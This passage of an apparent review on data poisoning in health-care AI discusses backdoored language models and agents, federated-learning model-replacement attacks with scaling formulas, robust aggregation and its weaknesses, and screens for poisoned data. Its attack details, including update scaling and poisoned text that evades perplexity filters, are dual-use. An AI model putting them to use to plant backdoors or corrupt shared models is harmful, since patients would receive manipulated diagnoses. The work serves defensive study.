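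A more direct repair worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that commercial models receive. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 brought its success rate below 30%. The Pythia backdoor almost disappeared. But the researchers chose these examples because they knew the backdoor involved German. A hospital that didn't know what a backdoor targeted wouldn't know whether to write examples about chest pain or warfarin. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

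Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later did so for small models. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and put them through three stages of clean post-training. The finished models were agents that carried out tasks on a computer, and the backdoor made them run a harmful command.

When the trigger could occur in a user's ordinary requests, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. When the trigger was an unusual string that an attacker would have to insert, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. The models almost never ran the command without a trigger, and poisoning did not lower their scores on ordinary tests.

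These percentages are higher than they would be for a single attempt, because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if at least one produced a harmful command. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% success rate would correspond to about 8% per try. If some were more vulnerable than others, the average per try would be higher. Even a low rate matters for a system that handles thousands of requests, but this backdoor is far from working every time.

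The attack also needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 of them. In single runs with the unusual string, cutting that number to 2,500 lowered the success rate from 20% to 1.4%.

Developers therefore cannot rely on clean post-training to remove a backdoor, and planting one that lasts may take many more documents than planting one at all. The rise with model size is worrying, but the largest model tested was still small, and the harmful command was fixed text. A backdoor that must adapt its advice to each patient could be harder to preserve.

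### The claim that 100 to 500 examples are enough in health care

Abtahi and colleagues write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI systems, regardless of dataset size. They support this with a table of six kinds of model, most of them matched to a clinical use, but much of the cited research has little to do with medicine.

For language models in clinical documentation, the table lists 250 to 500 samples and cites a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues attacked T5, an older general-purpose language model, and used 100 samples to make chosen phrases seem negative. The table cites the same paper for language models that several institutions train together. The model sizes in the documentation row, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, match Souly and colleagues' study instead, but the row's datasets have 1 million to 100 million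 tokens, while Souly and colleagues pretrained on at least 6 billion.

For clinical decision support, the table gives 100 to 250 samples and cites a 2023 paper by Rando and Tramèr on corrupted human feedback. Abtahi and colleagues add that such attacks succeed with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. But Clarke and colleagues report that, in the same paper, the attack failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests when less than about 5% of the feedback data was poisoned.

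The row on radiology and pathology networks cites the 2019 version of *BadNets*. The 2017 version used handwritten digits and traffic signs. The row on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, cites a 2018 paper, which predates them by two years. A footnote points to ten more sources in a supplement, which may support some of the figures better, but it doesn't match the sources to particular rows.

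The range is also too narrow for backdoors in general. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that makes an agent take an extra, hidden action. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but attacks with fewer than 750 never worked, even when poisoned examples made up almost half of the data.

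| Backdoor | Stage poisoned | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 | Failed |
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 50–90 | Success rate passed 80% |
| Hidden action (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 | Failed |
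| Hidden action (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 or more | Often worked |
| Harmful command (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, then clean post-training | 2,500 | 1.4% in 32 tries |

The medical backdoor experiments described earlier mostly report poisoning rates, from 0.4% for intensive care records to 40% for chest X-rays. They don't establish that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as a medical dataset grows. That number may well stay constant for a simple, unusual trigger, since the reasoning about $v$ applies to images and patient records as much as to text.

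The claim is weakest for attacks on patient groups, such as Abtahi and colleagues' own lung cancer example, which has 250 poisoned images among a million. Suppose the targeted group supplies 4% of the scans and 5% of its scans show cancer. The million scans then include 2,000 cancers from the group, and 250 false labels would affect one in eight of them. That seems unlikely to be enough, because the X-ray model of Kulkarni and colleagues still did reasonably well on young patients with half of their positive labels flipped. Choosing the labels carefully might help the attacker, though.

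In a dataset of 200,000 scans, the same group would have only 400 cancers, and 250 false labels would affect more than 60% of them. A larger dataset does protect against this kind of attack, as long as it includes more correctly labelled patients from the targeted group.

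## Poisoning when hospitals train a model together

Hospitals could build larger datasets by pooling their records, but privacy law and hospital policy often prevent this. Federated learning lets hospitals train one model together while each keeps its own records. However, no one outside a hospital can inspect the data behind its contribution.

### How a training round works

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google, mainly for mobile phones. A coordinating server runs many rounds of the same four steps:

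1. The server sends the current shared model to the participating sites.
2. Each site trains the model on its own records for a short time.
3. Each site sends back the changed parameters.
4. The server averages them into a new shared model.

In the averaging step, sites with more records count for more:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \theta_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $\theta_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of parameters that site $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of records it trained on, and $n$ is the total across all $K$ sites. A site's update, $\Delta_k$, is the difference between the parameters it sends back and the shared model it received. If the server relies on each site to report its own $n_k$, a dishonest site can exaggerate it. For example, if one of 20 hospitals with equal numbers of records claimed ten times its real number, its weight would rise from 5% to 34%.

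In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites to train a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The more recent Cancer AI Alliance links four American cancer centres, which were testing eight pilot projects in March 2026, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four.

Hospitals are also starting to train language models together. The US National Cancer Institute is funding four centres to fine-tune the medical language model MedGemma on their own data and combine the results (NCI, 2026). Topaloglu, in *Questions Answered*, says the institute's goal is to connect 74 cancer centres. Corrupted fine-tuning examples at one centre could then affect a model that all of them use.

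### Bad data or a bad update

An insider can corrupt a hospital's records, for instance by label flipping, and let the training software run as usual. Someone who controls the training computer can also alter the update before the hospital sends it.

Suppose 20 hospitals, whose updates count equally, together train the pneumonia detector from the section on backdoors, in which a parameter $v$ controls the response to a hidden mark. Only the attacker's X-rays carry the mark, so the other 19 hospitals never change $v$. The attacker wants to move $v$ from 0 to −10, which would cut a marked patient's predicted probability of pneumonia from 98% to 0.2%. If the attacker's hospital trains on poisoned X-rays and sends an update of −10, averaging reduces the change to −0.5, and the predicted probability falls only to 97%. If the attacker multiplies the update by 20 and sends −200, the average is −10.

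The same trick can replace the entire model. If $\theta^\star$ is the model the attacker wants, the attacker sends

$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = 20\,(\theta^\star - \theta_t)$$

and the new shared model is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{20}\Big(\Delta_{\text{attacker}} + \sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_k\Big) \approx \theta^\star$$

The approximation holds when the other 19 updates add up to almost nothing, as they do near the end of training.

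*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with ordinary photographs and 100 simulated participants, ten of them chosen at random in each round. A single scaled-up update gave the shared model a backdoor that worked almost every time at first and then gradually faded, without reducing accuracy on other images. Poisoning one participant's data for one round, without scaling up the update, had no such effect. When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the participants and scaling up their updates worked as well as controlling 20% and only poisoning their data.

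Scaling up the malicious parameters doesn't always help the attacker much. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying them by 5 and by 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and made the model less accurate. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, found that several attacks lost much of their effect under practical conditions. One reason is that an attacker in a network of phones rarely takes part in training. If the server picks 10% of participants at random each round, a given participant has a 0.001% chance of being in five particular rounds in a row.

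That reassurance doesn't apply to hospitals, because a small network can include every site in every round. In the pneumonia example, an attacker who retrains towards −10 each round, without any scaling, moves $v$ a twentieth of the remaining distance each time. After 20 rounds, $v$ is about −6.4, and the marked patient's probability has fallen from 98% to 7%. In a real neural network, the other hospitals' clean data would slow this down.

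### Limiting the size of each update

A coordinator can shrink every update that exceeds a fixed length $M$:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}$$

The length $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters. Updates of length $M$ or less stay unchanged, and longer ones are scaled down to length $M$ without changing direction. With 20 equally weighted hospitals, each can move the shared model by at most $M/20$ per round, so an attacker gains nothing by scaling an update beyond length $M$.

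With $M = 2$, the attacker's −200 becomes −2, so $v$ moves by only 0.1 per round and would take 100 rounds to reach −10. After 20 rounds, $v$ is at −2. The patient who started at 98% is still at 87%, but a borderline patient who started at 60% is down to 17%. If five hospitals collude, they can move $v$ to −10 in 20 rounds.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, used handwritten digits from 3,383 people to test such limits on the size of updates. Each round had 30 participants, one of whom was always an attacker. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas a limit of 5 worked only when the server also added a little random noise to the parameters. The limit therefore has to be close to the size of ordinary updates, and the right value depends on the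 task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a limit cut a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% on images but left it at 60% to 70% on text from Reddit.

Size limits are weaker protection against corrupted records. A hospital that trains normally on false labels may well send an update of normal length.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

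With any weighted average of the sites' updates, one site can choose its update to produce whatever result it wants. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no such average tolerates even one malicious site. Robust rules replace the average with a method that extreme values affect less.

| Rule | What the coordinator does | How many bad sites it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value for each parameter separately | Fewer than half, with no estimate needed |
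| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | No more than the share dropped at each end, which must be under half |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that is closest to its neighbours | A number $f$ chosen in advance, with at least $2f+3$ sites in total |

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean. They also split a set of handwritten digits among 40 simulated machines and changed every label on two of them. With plain averaging, the changed labels lowered a logistic regression model's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

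Krum comes from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*. It gives each update a score,

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to update $k$ and $n$ is now the number of sites. With 20 hospitals and an assumed three attackers, the score adds up the squared distances to the 15 nearest updates. The coordinator applies the update with the lowest score and discards the other 19. If an attacker manages to submit the winning update, no honest ones dilute it, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack more effective.

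The median has a different weakness. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that an attacker can make a change that is small for each parameter but large when added up over all of them.

Small networks get less protection from any of these rules. Krum's guarantee against one bad site requires at least five sites, one more than the Cancer AI Alliance has. With four sites, the median is the average of the two middle values. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values then gives the same result. If an attacker sends a huge value, it is left out of that average, but so is the lowest honest value, which shifts the result towards the higher honest values.

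Few developers use robust rules by default. Of 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, 11 listed no protection against poisoning.

### Why an unusual hospital can look like an attacker

The guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean assume that all honest sites draw their data from the same population, but hospitals treat different populations. Suppose 18 of the 20 are general hospitals that treat only adults, one is a children's hospital and one belongs to the attacker. The model has a parameter for a feature that appears only on children's X-rays. The children's hospital sends an update of +3 for it, and the other 19 send 0. The median is 0, so the shared model never learns the feature.

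The median blocks the backdoor for the same reason. Only the attacker sends a change to $v$, and the other 19 hospitals send zero, so the median is zero. The coordinator can't tell from the updates alone whether one hospital invented a feature or is the only one that sees it.

This can happen even with no attacker in the network. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives examples in which the median and Krum always select an update from the most common classes, so the model never learns the others. It also proves that these rules fail on some simple problems that ordinary averaging solves, no matter how many honest sites take part. Real neural networks share parameters between patient groups, so the children's hospital would probably lose less with one than it does here, but patients in small groups are again the ones at risk.

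Krum performs worst when sites differ, because it uses only one site's update per round. In *SpectralKrum*'s experiments, Krum's accuracy averaged 26% to 28% across the attacks, lower than the simple median's. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) describes some newer methods in which the coordinator tests each update on a small trusted dataset. This test helps the children's hospital only if the dataset includes children.

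### Experiments with medical data

The most informative medical test is in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026). Their model turns a brain MRI into an artificial CT scan, so that doctors can plan radiotherapy without taking a real one. Four centres trained it together for 20 rounds, and a fifth, with 23 patients, was used only for testing. The researchers poisoned one of the four training centres at a time by blending random noise into its training scans.

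The table gives the average error at the fifth centre in Hounsfield units, the CT brightness scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. The first figure in each pair is for plain averaging and the second is for the median.

| Poisoned centre | Patients there | 10% noise | 50% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 111 / 111 | 122 / 116 | 192 / 115 |
| B | 14 | 104 / 108 | 117 / 115 | 223 / 111 |
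| C | 21 | 119 / 109 | 180 / 119 | 624 / 124 |
| D | 29 | 121 / 109 | 207 / 114 | 787 / 131 |

Without poisoning, the error was 107 with plain averaging and 109 with the median. Under plain averaging, poisoning the largest centres did the most damage, as expected from the weights in the formula. The median prevented most of this damage, but when centre D sent updates trained on pure noise, the error was still 20% above normal. Even when the median keeps out D's bad updates, the model still lacks the data from D's 29 patients.

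Raggio and colleagues warn that 10% noise may be impossible to distinguish from normal differences between scanners. This is plausible, but they didn't test a detector, and with the median in place this noise did almost no harm at the fifth centre. Random noise is also a crude attack. A malicious site that made bone slightly too bright in every scan would bias the model in one direction, which could affect radiation doses more.

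Backdoors can work in medical networks too. *Secure yet fragile* tested them on image-and-text models trained by federated learning. Under plain averaging, the attack success rate was as high as 99.93% on one set of tissue images and 100% on another. The results varied with the training method and the dataset. Against one method, the attack success rate was 0% on organ scans, but that method remained highly vulnerable on tissue images.

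The glioblastoma network offers evidence from real hospitals, though it involved no attacker. Pati and colleagues monitored the shared model's score during training and could correct labelling errors that lowered it noticeably. They found subtler errors only after training, by looking for sites where the model scored poorly. At one of these, Site 48, some of the tumour outlines were wrong. These errors did not lower the model's average performance across the network, which suggests that a network of 71 sites can tolerate accidental errors from one of them.

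An attacker might not stand out the way Site 48 did. That site had low scores because the shared model had not learned the site's errors, but a model that has learned a backdoor can score well on the attacker's own test cases. The attacker's site also calculates its own score, so it could report a false one.

### Secure aggregation hides what the coordinator needs to inspect

Keeping records at each hospital doesn't fully protect patients, because the model updates that hospitals share can reveal information about the training data. Raggio and colleagues tested whether the server's operator could tell if a particular patient's scans were in a centre's training set. The operator could, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, although the test assumed the operator already had copies of the scans.

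Secure aggregation is the usual remedy. Each pair of hospitals agrees on secret random numbers, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update alone looks meaningless, but the random numbers cancel out in the total, so the server can compute only the sum of the updates. In Raggio and colleagues' test, this lowered the attacker's AUROC to between 0.23 and 0.56 without making the artificial CT scans worse. They call those values near-random, which is fair for three of the centres. But at centre A, where the AUROC was 0.23, an attacker who reversed every guess would score 0.77. Centre A had only 15 patients, so its result could be due to chance.

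Secure aggregation also hides an attacker's update. A server that receives only the sum of the updates can't calculate their median, compare distances for Krum or detect that one update is 20 times too long. It also can't trace a backdoor to the hospital that sent it. Raggio and colleagues describe secure aggregation and the median as complementary defences, but tested them in separate experiments. The ordinary median needs the individual updates that secure aggregation conceals.

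A size limit is easier to enforce while keeping updates secret. Sun and colleagues point to range proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a site prove its update is within the limit without revealing the update. In 2019 they considered efficient versions an open research problem. Unlike a network of anonymous phones, hospitals can also agree by contract to let a trusted coordinator see their updates. They could then use the median, but they would face the privacy risk that Raggio and colleagues measured.

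## Screening training data and limiting the influence of each record

A hospital that trains a model on its own records can inspect each one, which the coordinator of a federated network can't do. The hospital can check where the records came from and look for ones that don't fit with the rest. It can also assume that some bad records will get through, and train the model so that a few of them can't determine its answers.

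### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash reveals whether a file has changed, but anyone who alters the file can publish a new hash along with it. A digital signature prevents this because the signer combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signer signed that exact file.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in the United States, Britain and New Zealand recommend signing the original dataset and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version. They also recommend recording every change, even a cropped image, in an append-only log, where people can add entries but not edit old ones. They advise developers to check the database's certificate before every training run, and to stop and audit the data if the check fails.

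These measures would expose some of the attacks described earlier. If someone altered one image in a public copy of a skin lesion dataset, the copy would no longer match the signature on the original. In Alparslan's attack, the attacker could delete the planted row after the model made its prediction, but an append-only log would still contain it. An investigator who suspected one staff account could list every record that account had changed.

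However, a signature proves only that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. The guidance similarly notes that content credentials, a kind of signed label for media files, don't show whether the content is true. If an intruder adds a tumour to a CT scan on its way to the archive, as Mirsky and colleagues did, and the archive then signs the scan, it will pass every later signature check. A coder who changes 40 outcomes under their own login produces 40 validly signed changes. The log shows who made them, but someone needs a reason to check it.

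### Screens for unusual records

Most statistical screens rest on the idea that a record has to be unusual to do much damage. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of them:

| Screen | Records it removes |
|---|---|
| Distance from the average | Those far from the average record with the same label |
| Distance along one line | Those far from that average in the direction that separates the two classes |
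| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits worst |
| Main patterns | Those that don't follow the patterns behind most of the variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

In each case the defender discards a fixed share of every class, such as the most extreme 5%, and trains on the rest. (TRIM, the defence for dosing models, is a repeated version of the loss screen.)

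None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could get past these screens, so they designed three that could. With 3% poisoned data and the screens in place, the error rate of a linear classifier rose from 3% to 24% on a set of emails and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews. Their attacks place poisoned records close together, so each has near neighbours and looks normal. To get past the other screens, the attacker searches for the most harmful records that those screens would accept.

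This attacker knew the training data, test cases and training method, and aimed only to raise the overall error rate, which an ordinary test would reveal. The result still matters for every screen below, because a screen that catches attacks not designed to evade it may fail against an attacker who knows about it.

A targeted attack may not require unusual records. The 40 changed labels in the earlier example belonged to real patients with real measurements, and most patients like them had no complication, so a screen would find nothing unusual.

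### Screens for wrong labels

Confident learning, which the open-source program Cleanlab carries out, looks for labels that disagree with the rest of the data:

1. Split the data into several parts. Predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no record influences its own prediction.
2. For each class $j$, calculate a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the model gives to $j$ among the records labelled $j$.
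3. Flag a record with some other label if the model gives it a probability of at least $t_j$ for class $j$.

The thresholds allow for the model's generally lower confidence in some classes. *TSSP‐UNet* uses the method to correct accidental labeling errors in pathology images, and *Confident Learning-Based Label Correction for Retinal Image Segmentation* does the same for images of the eye.

This screen would probably catch an attacker more reliably when the input largely determines the label. When Kulkarni and colleagues changed half of the pneumonia labels in young patients to "no finding", their model still recognised pneumonia in that group fairly well. Its predictions would have disagreed with many of the false labels, so the screen might have flagged them. But no threshold can separate the 40 changed outcomes from genuine ones, because those patients have the same predicted risk as the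 patients in their group who really had no complication. The method is therefore more promising for diagnosis than for prognosis.

A second, independent assessment also helps against honest mistakes. If two assessments are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree in about three quarters of cases, and only 3% of the agreed answers are wrong. A simulation with breast cancer data in *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* produced almost the same figures. The calculation fails if one person can influence both assessments, or if both doctors look at the same altered scan.

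### Traces of a backdoor inside the model

In a poisoned dataset, some images labelled "healthy" are genuine and others carry the trigger. A network trained on them classifies both groups as healthy, but using different features. Two methods from 2018 look for that difference in the network's internal activity.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed the following procedure:

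1. Train the network on all the data, including any poisoned images.
2. For each training image, record the activity of the last layer before the output, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Take the images that share a label, compress each list to ten numbers, and sort the images into two clusters.
4. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next label.

Step 4 is necessary because the sorting always produces two clusters, even from clean data. One option is to compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a poisoned cluster is usually small. A slower but more reliable option is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see how it labels those images. If most of them get a different label from the one in the training data, they are probably poisoned.

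The clusters matched the poisoned and clean images almost perfectly on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave an F1 score of 16%, so the separation came from what the network had learned. The clusters separated poisoned from clean data perfectly on traffic signs and film reviews.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image instead of sorting the images into groups. For image $x_i$, the score is

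$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar R) \cdot v \big)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the list of numbers from a late layer of the network and $\bar R$ is the average list for all images with the same label. The vector $v$, called the top singular vector, is the direction in which those lists vary most. If a trigger has split the class into two groups, the gap between the groups is often the largest source of variation, so $v$ points from one group to the other. The method measures how far each image lies from the average along $v$, squares the distance, removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network.

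Tran and colleagues proved that this works if the two groups are far enough apart. A distance of $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ is enough, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma$ limits the spread within each group. That is about $8\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned and about $24\sigma$ when 1% is, so the guarantee requires a larger distance when a smaller share of the images is poisoned.

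They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 in each of ten classes, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. It usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, though in the worst case shown 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the trigger worked barely more often than on a clean network. But the user has to give the method an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and it removes 1.5 times that many from every class. With a limit of 250, it discards 3,750 images across the ten classes, at least 3,500 of them genuine.

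Subtler attacks soon exposed weaknesses in these screening methods. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger. For most pairs of classes, spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800, even though the researchers had specified which class to search. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activation clustering struggles when the trigger is a single pixel.

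### A test on chest X-rays

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tried both methods on CIFAR-10 and on a public set of 4,708 chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia. Poisoned images had a false label and a small white square in one corner. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Images | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Poisoned images found by clustering | AUROC of spectral score |
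|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.99 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.94 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.55 |

Detection on X-rays was nearly perfect. The AUROC fell because Tamang ranks images within each class, so the highest-ranked clean images in the other class can tie with the poisoned images. At a 10% poisoning rate, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.90.

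On CIFAR-10, both methods failed at the highest poisoning rate, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The clustering program flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the images in its class, and poisoned images made up half of the target class. Tamang thinks this is probably why clustering failed but has no explanation for the failure of the spectral score. The score's formula may explain it, because the average of two groups of the same size lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and get similar scores.

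Both methods therefore assume that the poisoned images are a minority of their class. An attacker who wants the model to label sick patients as healthy adds images to the "healthy" class, which is usually large, so the assumption holds. For a rare diagnosis with 60 genuine images, 60 poisoned ones would be enough to make the assumption false.

These X-rays were only 28 pixels wide, and the white square is the easiest kind of trigger to detect. Tamang did not test triggers hidden in the image frequencies, like those of Feng and colleagues. The clustering method flagged none of the clean X-rays, but in two of the five runs it wrongly flagged 3% or more of the clean CIFAR-10 images, for no known reason.

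Newer screens do better on ordinary photographs. *SCR* (2026) found at least 98% of the poisoned images in every test, with an average false-alarm rate below 2%, and flagged nothing in clean datasets. Every older method in the comparison missed most of the poisoned images from at least one attack on each dataset. The tests included an attack designed to blend in, but other researchers have had little time to design attacks against SCR itself.

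### Screens for text

Screens for language-model data have done much worse. A common method discards text with high perplexity, because planted phrases often read unnaturally. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), however, the poisoned examples had lower perplexity than the clean ones in all three tasks. With a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, the screen caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, so a perplexity screen might flag genuine notes before well-written false ones.

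*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones, all mathematics questions and answers, and tested whether several anomaly detectors and a language model judge could find them. The best method had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed most of the poisoned examples. AI agents also seldom notice bad data they come across while working. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), agents flagged poisoned datasets in 6% of 450 runs, and no combination of agent and instructions exceeded 14%.

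Anthropic has warned that filtering may not be enough, even in principle, when one model trains on another's output, because hidden statistical patterns in that output can carry unwanted traits. The German backdoor experiment of Clarke and colleagues involved such patterns. This could matter for hospitals whose notes come from AI scribes. None of these tests used clinical text, and false medical claims might be easier to catch because a reviewer can check them against guidelines.

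### Tracing an error back to its source

The influence approximation, which estimates how much one record changes a model, can also be used to screen training data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) calculates how strongly each training example affects a summarisation model's loss on 1,000 clean documents, and treats examples with unusually high scores as suspicious. A faster version of the calculation took less than an hour on one graphics processor for a model with 400 million parameters. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses similar scores to find examples that make a language model's output toxic, and suppresses their influence during training.

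Tran and colleagues point out that influence scores don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on ordinary test cases. The scores should be more useful after an incident. Once a hospital has found a wrong diagnosis, it can use them to look for the training records that contributed most to the error and check who supplied those records. But if 40 changed labels in a group of 400 caused the error, each has only a small effect, and the highest-scoring records may not look suspicious.

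### Splitting the data and voting

Every screen depends on some guess about what poisoned data looks like. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid the guess by limiting what any record can do:

1. Calculate a number from each record's own content, and use it to assign the record to one of $k$ parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. For a new patient, let every model vote, and return the answer with the most votes.

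Adding or removing a record affects only one part, and so at most one vote. For this to hold, each record's assignment must depend on that record alone. If the program dealt out records in order, one extra record at the start would move all the others to different parts.

Suppose 51 models vote on a scan, 38 for "no cancer" and 13 for "cancer". An attacker who adds or removes 12 records can turn at most 12 votes, which leaves "no cancer" ahead by 26 to 25. A thirteenth record could reverse the result. In general, if the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of records that can't change the answer is

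$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. (With an even number of votes, the rule for settling ties can lower the result by one.) An altered record counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion, because its new content may put it in a different part. The guarantee therefore covers six altered records. If the assignment ignores labels, a flipped label stays in the same part and counts only once.

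The hospital doesn't need clean data to use the formula. If its present data gives a vote of 38 to 13, any version that differs by at most 12 insertions or removals would have given the same answer. That includes the version without the attacker's records, if the attacker added no more than 12. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

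This gives less protection on harder tasks. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the model's predictions on at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or removed training images. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they could do so against only nine. Medical images are probably closer to CIFAR-10 in difficulty, and the insiders that Abtahi and colleagues describe plant about 250 images.

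A hospital could get more protection from the method by assigning records to parts according to who entered them. If all of one person's records go into the same part, that person controls at most one vote, however many records they alter. The vote of 38 to 13 would then withstand 12 corrupt members of staff. Levine and Feizi did not test this, but it follows from the same argument. It works only if the hospital can trust its log of who entered each record.

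The guarantee doesn't cover anything the models have in common. If all 51 start from the same downloaded network and that network has a backdoor, they may all vote the wrong way.

### What voting costs in rare diseases

Each of the 51 models learns from one part of the data, about 2% of the total. If the hospital has 60 cases of a rare disease, each part would contain about one case on average. With random assignment, roughly 30% of the parts (15 or 16) would contain none. The models trained on those parts can't vote for the disease, and the others have to learn to recognise it from a handful of examples.

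For a new patient with the disease, the likely vote is 51 to 0 against disease. By the formula, an attacker would need at least 26 records to change that result, so this wrong answer has the strongest guarantee the system can give. The guarantee applies only to the answer's stability, not its correctness.

Using fewer parts would help patients with the rare disease but weaken the protection. With five parts, each would have about 12 cases, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only two inserted or removed records. Levine and Feizi also tested a defence against label flipping in which every model trains on all the images but only its own part's labels. It could guarantee the classification of half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flipped labels, but each model would still have only one labelled case of the rare disease.

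*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat better guarantees by using each record in several models. Much larger gains may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproved conjecture is true, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the models learn as much as possible from little data.

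### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each record's influence to protect patients. The training software typically caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise, so that training would be almost as likely to produce the same model if any one patient's record were missing. Formally, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^b$, where $b$ is the privacy budget (usually written epsilon).

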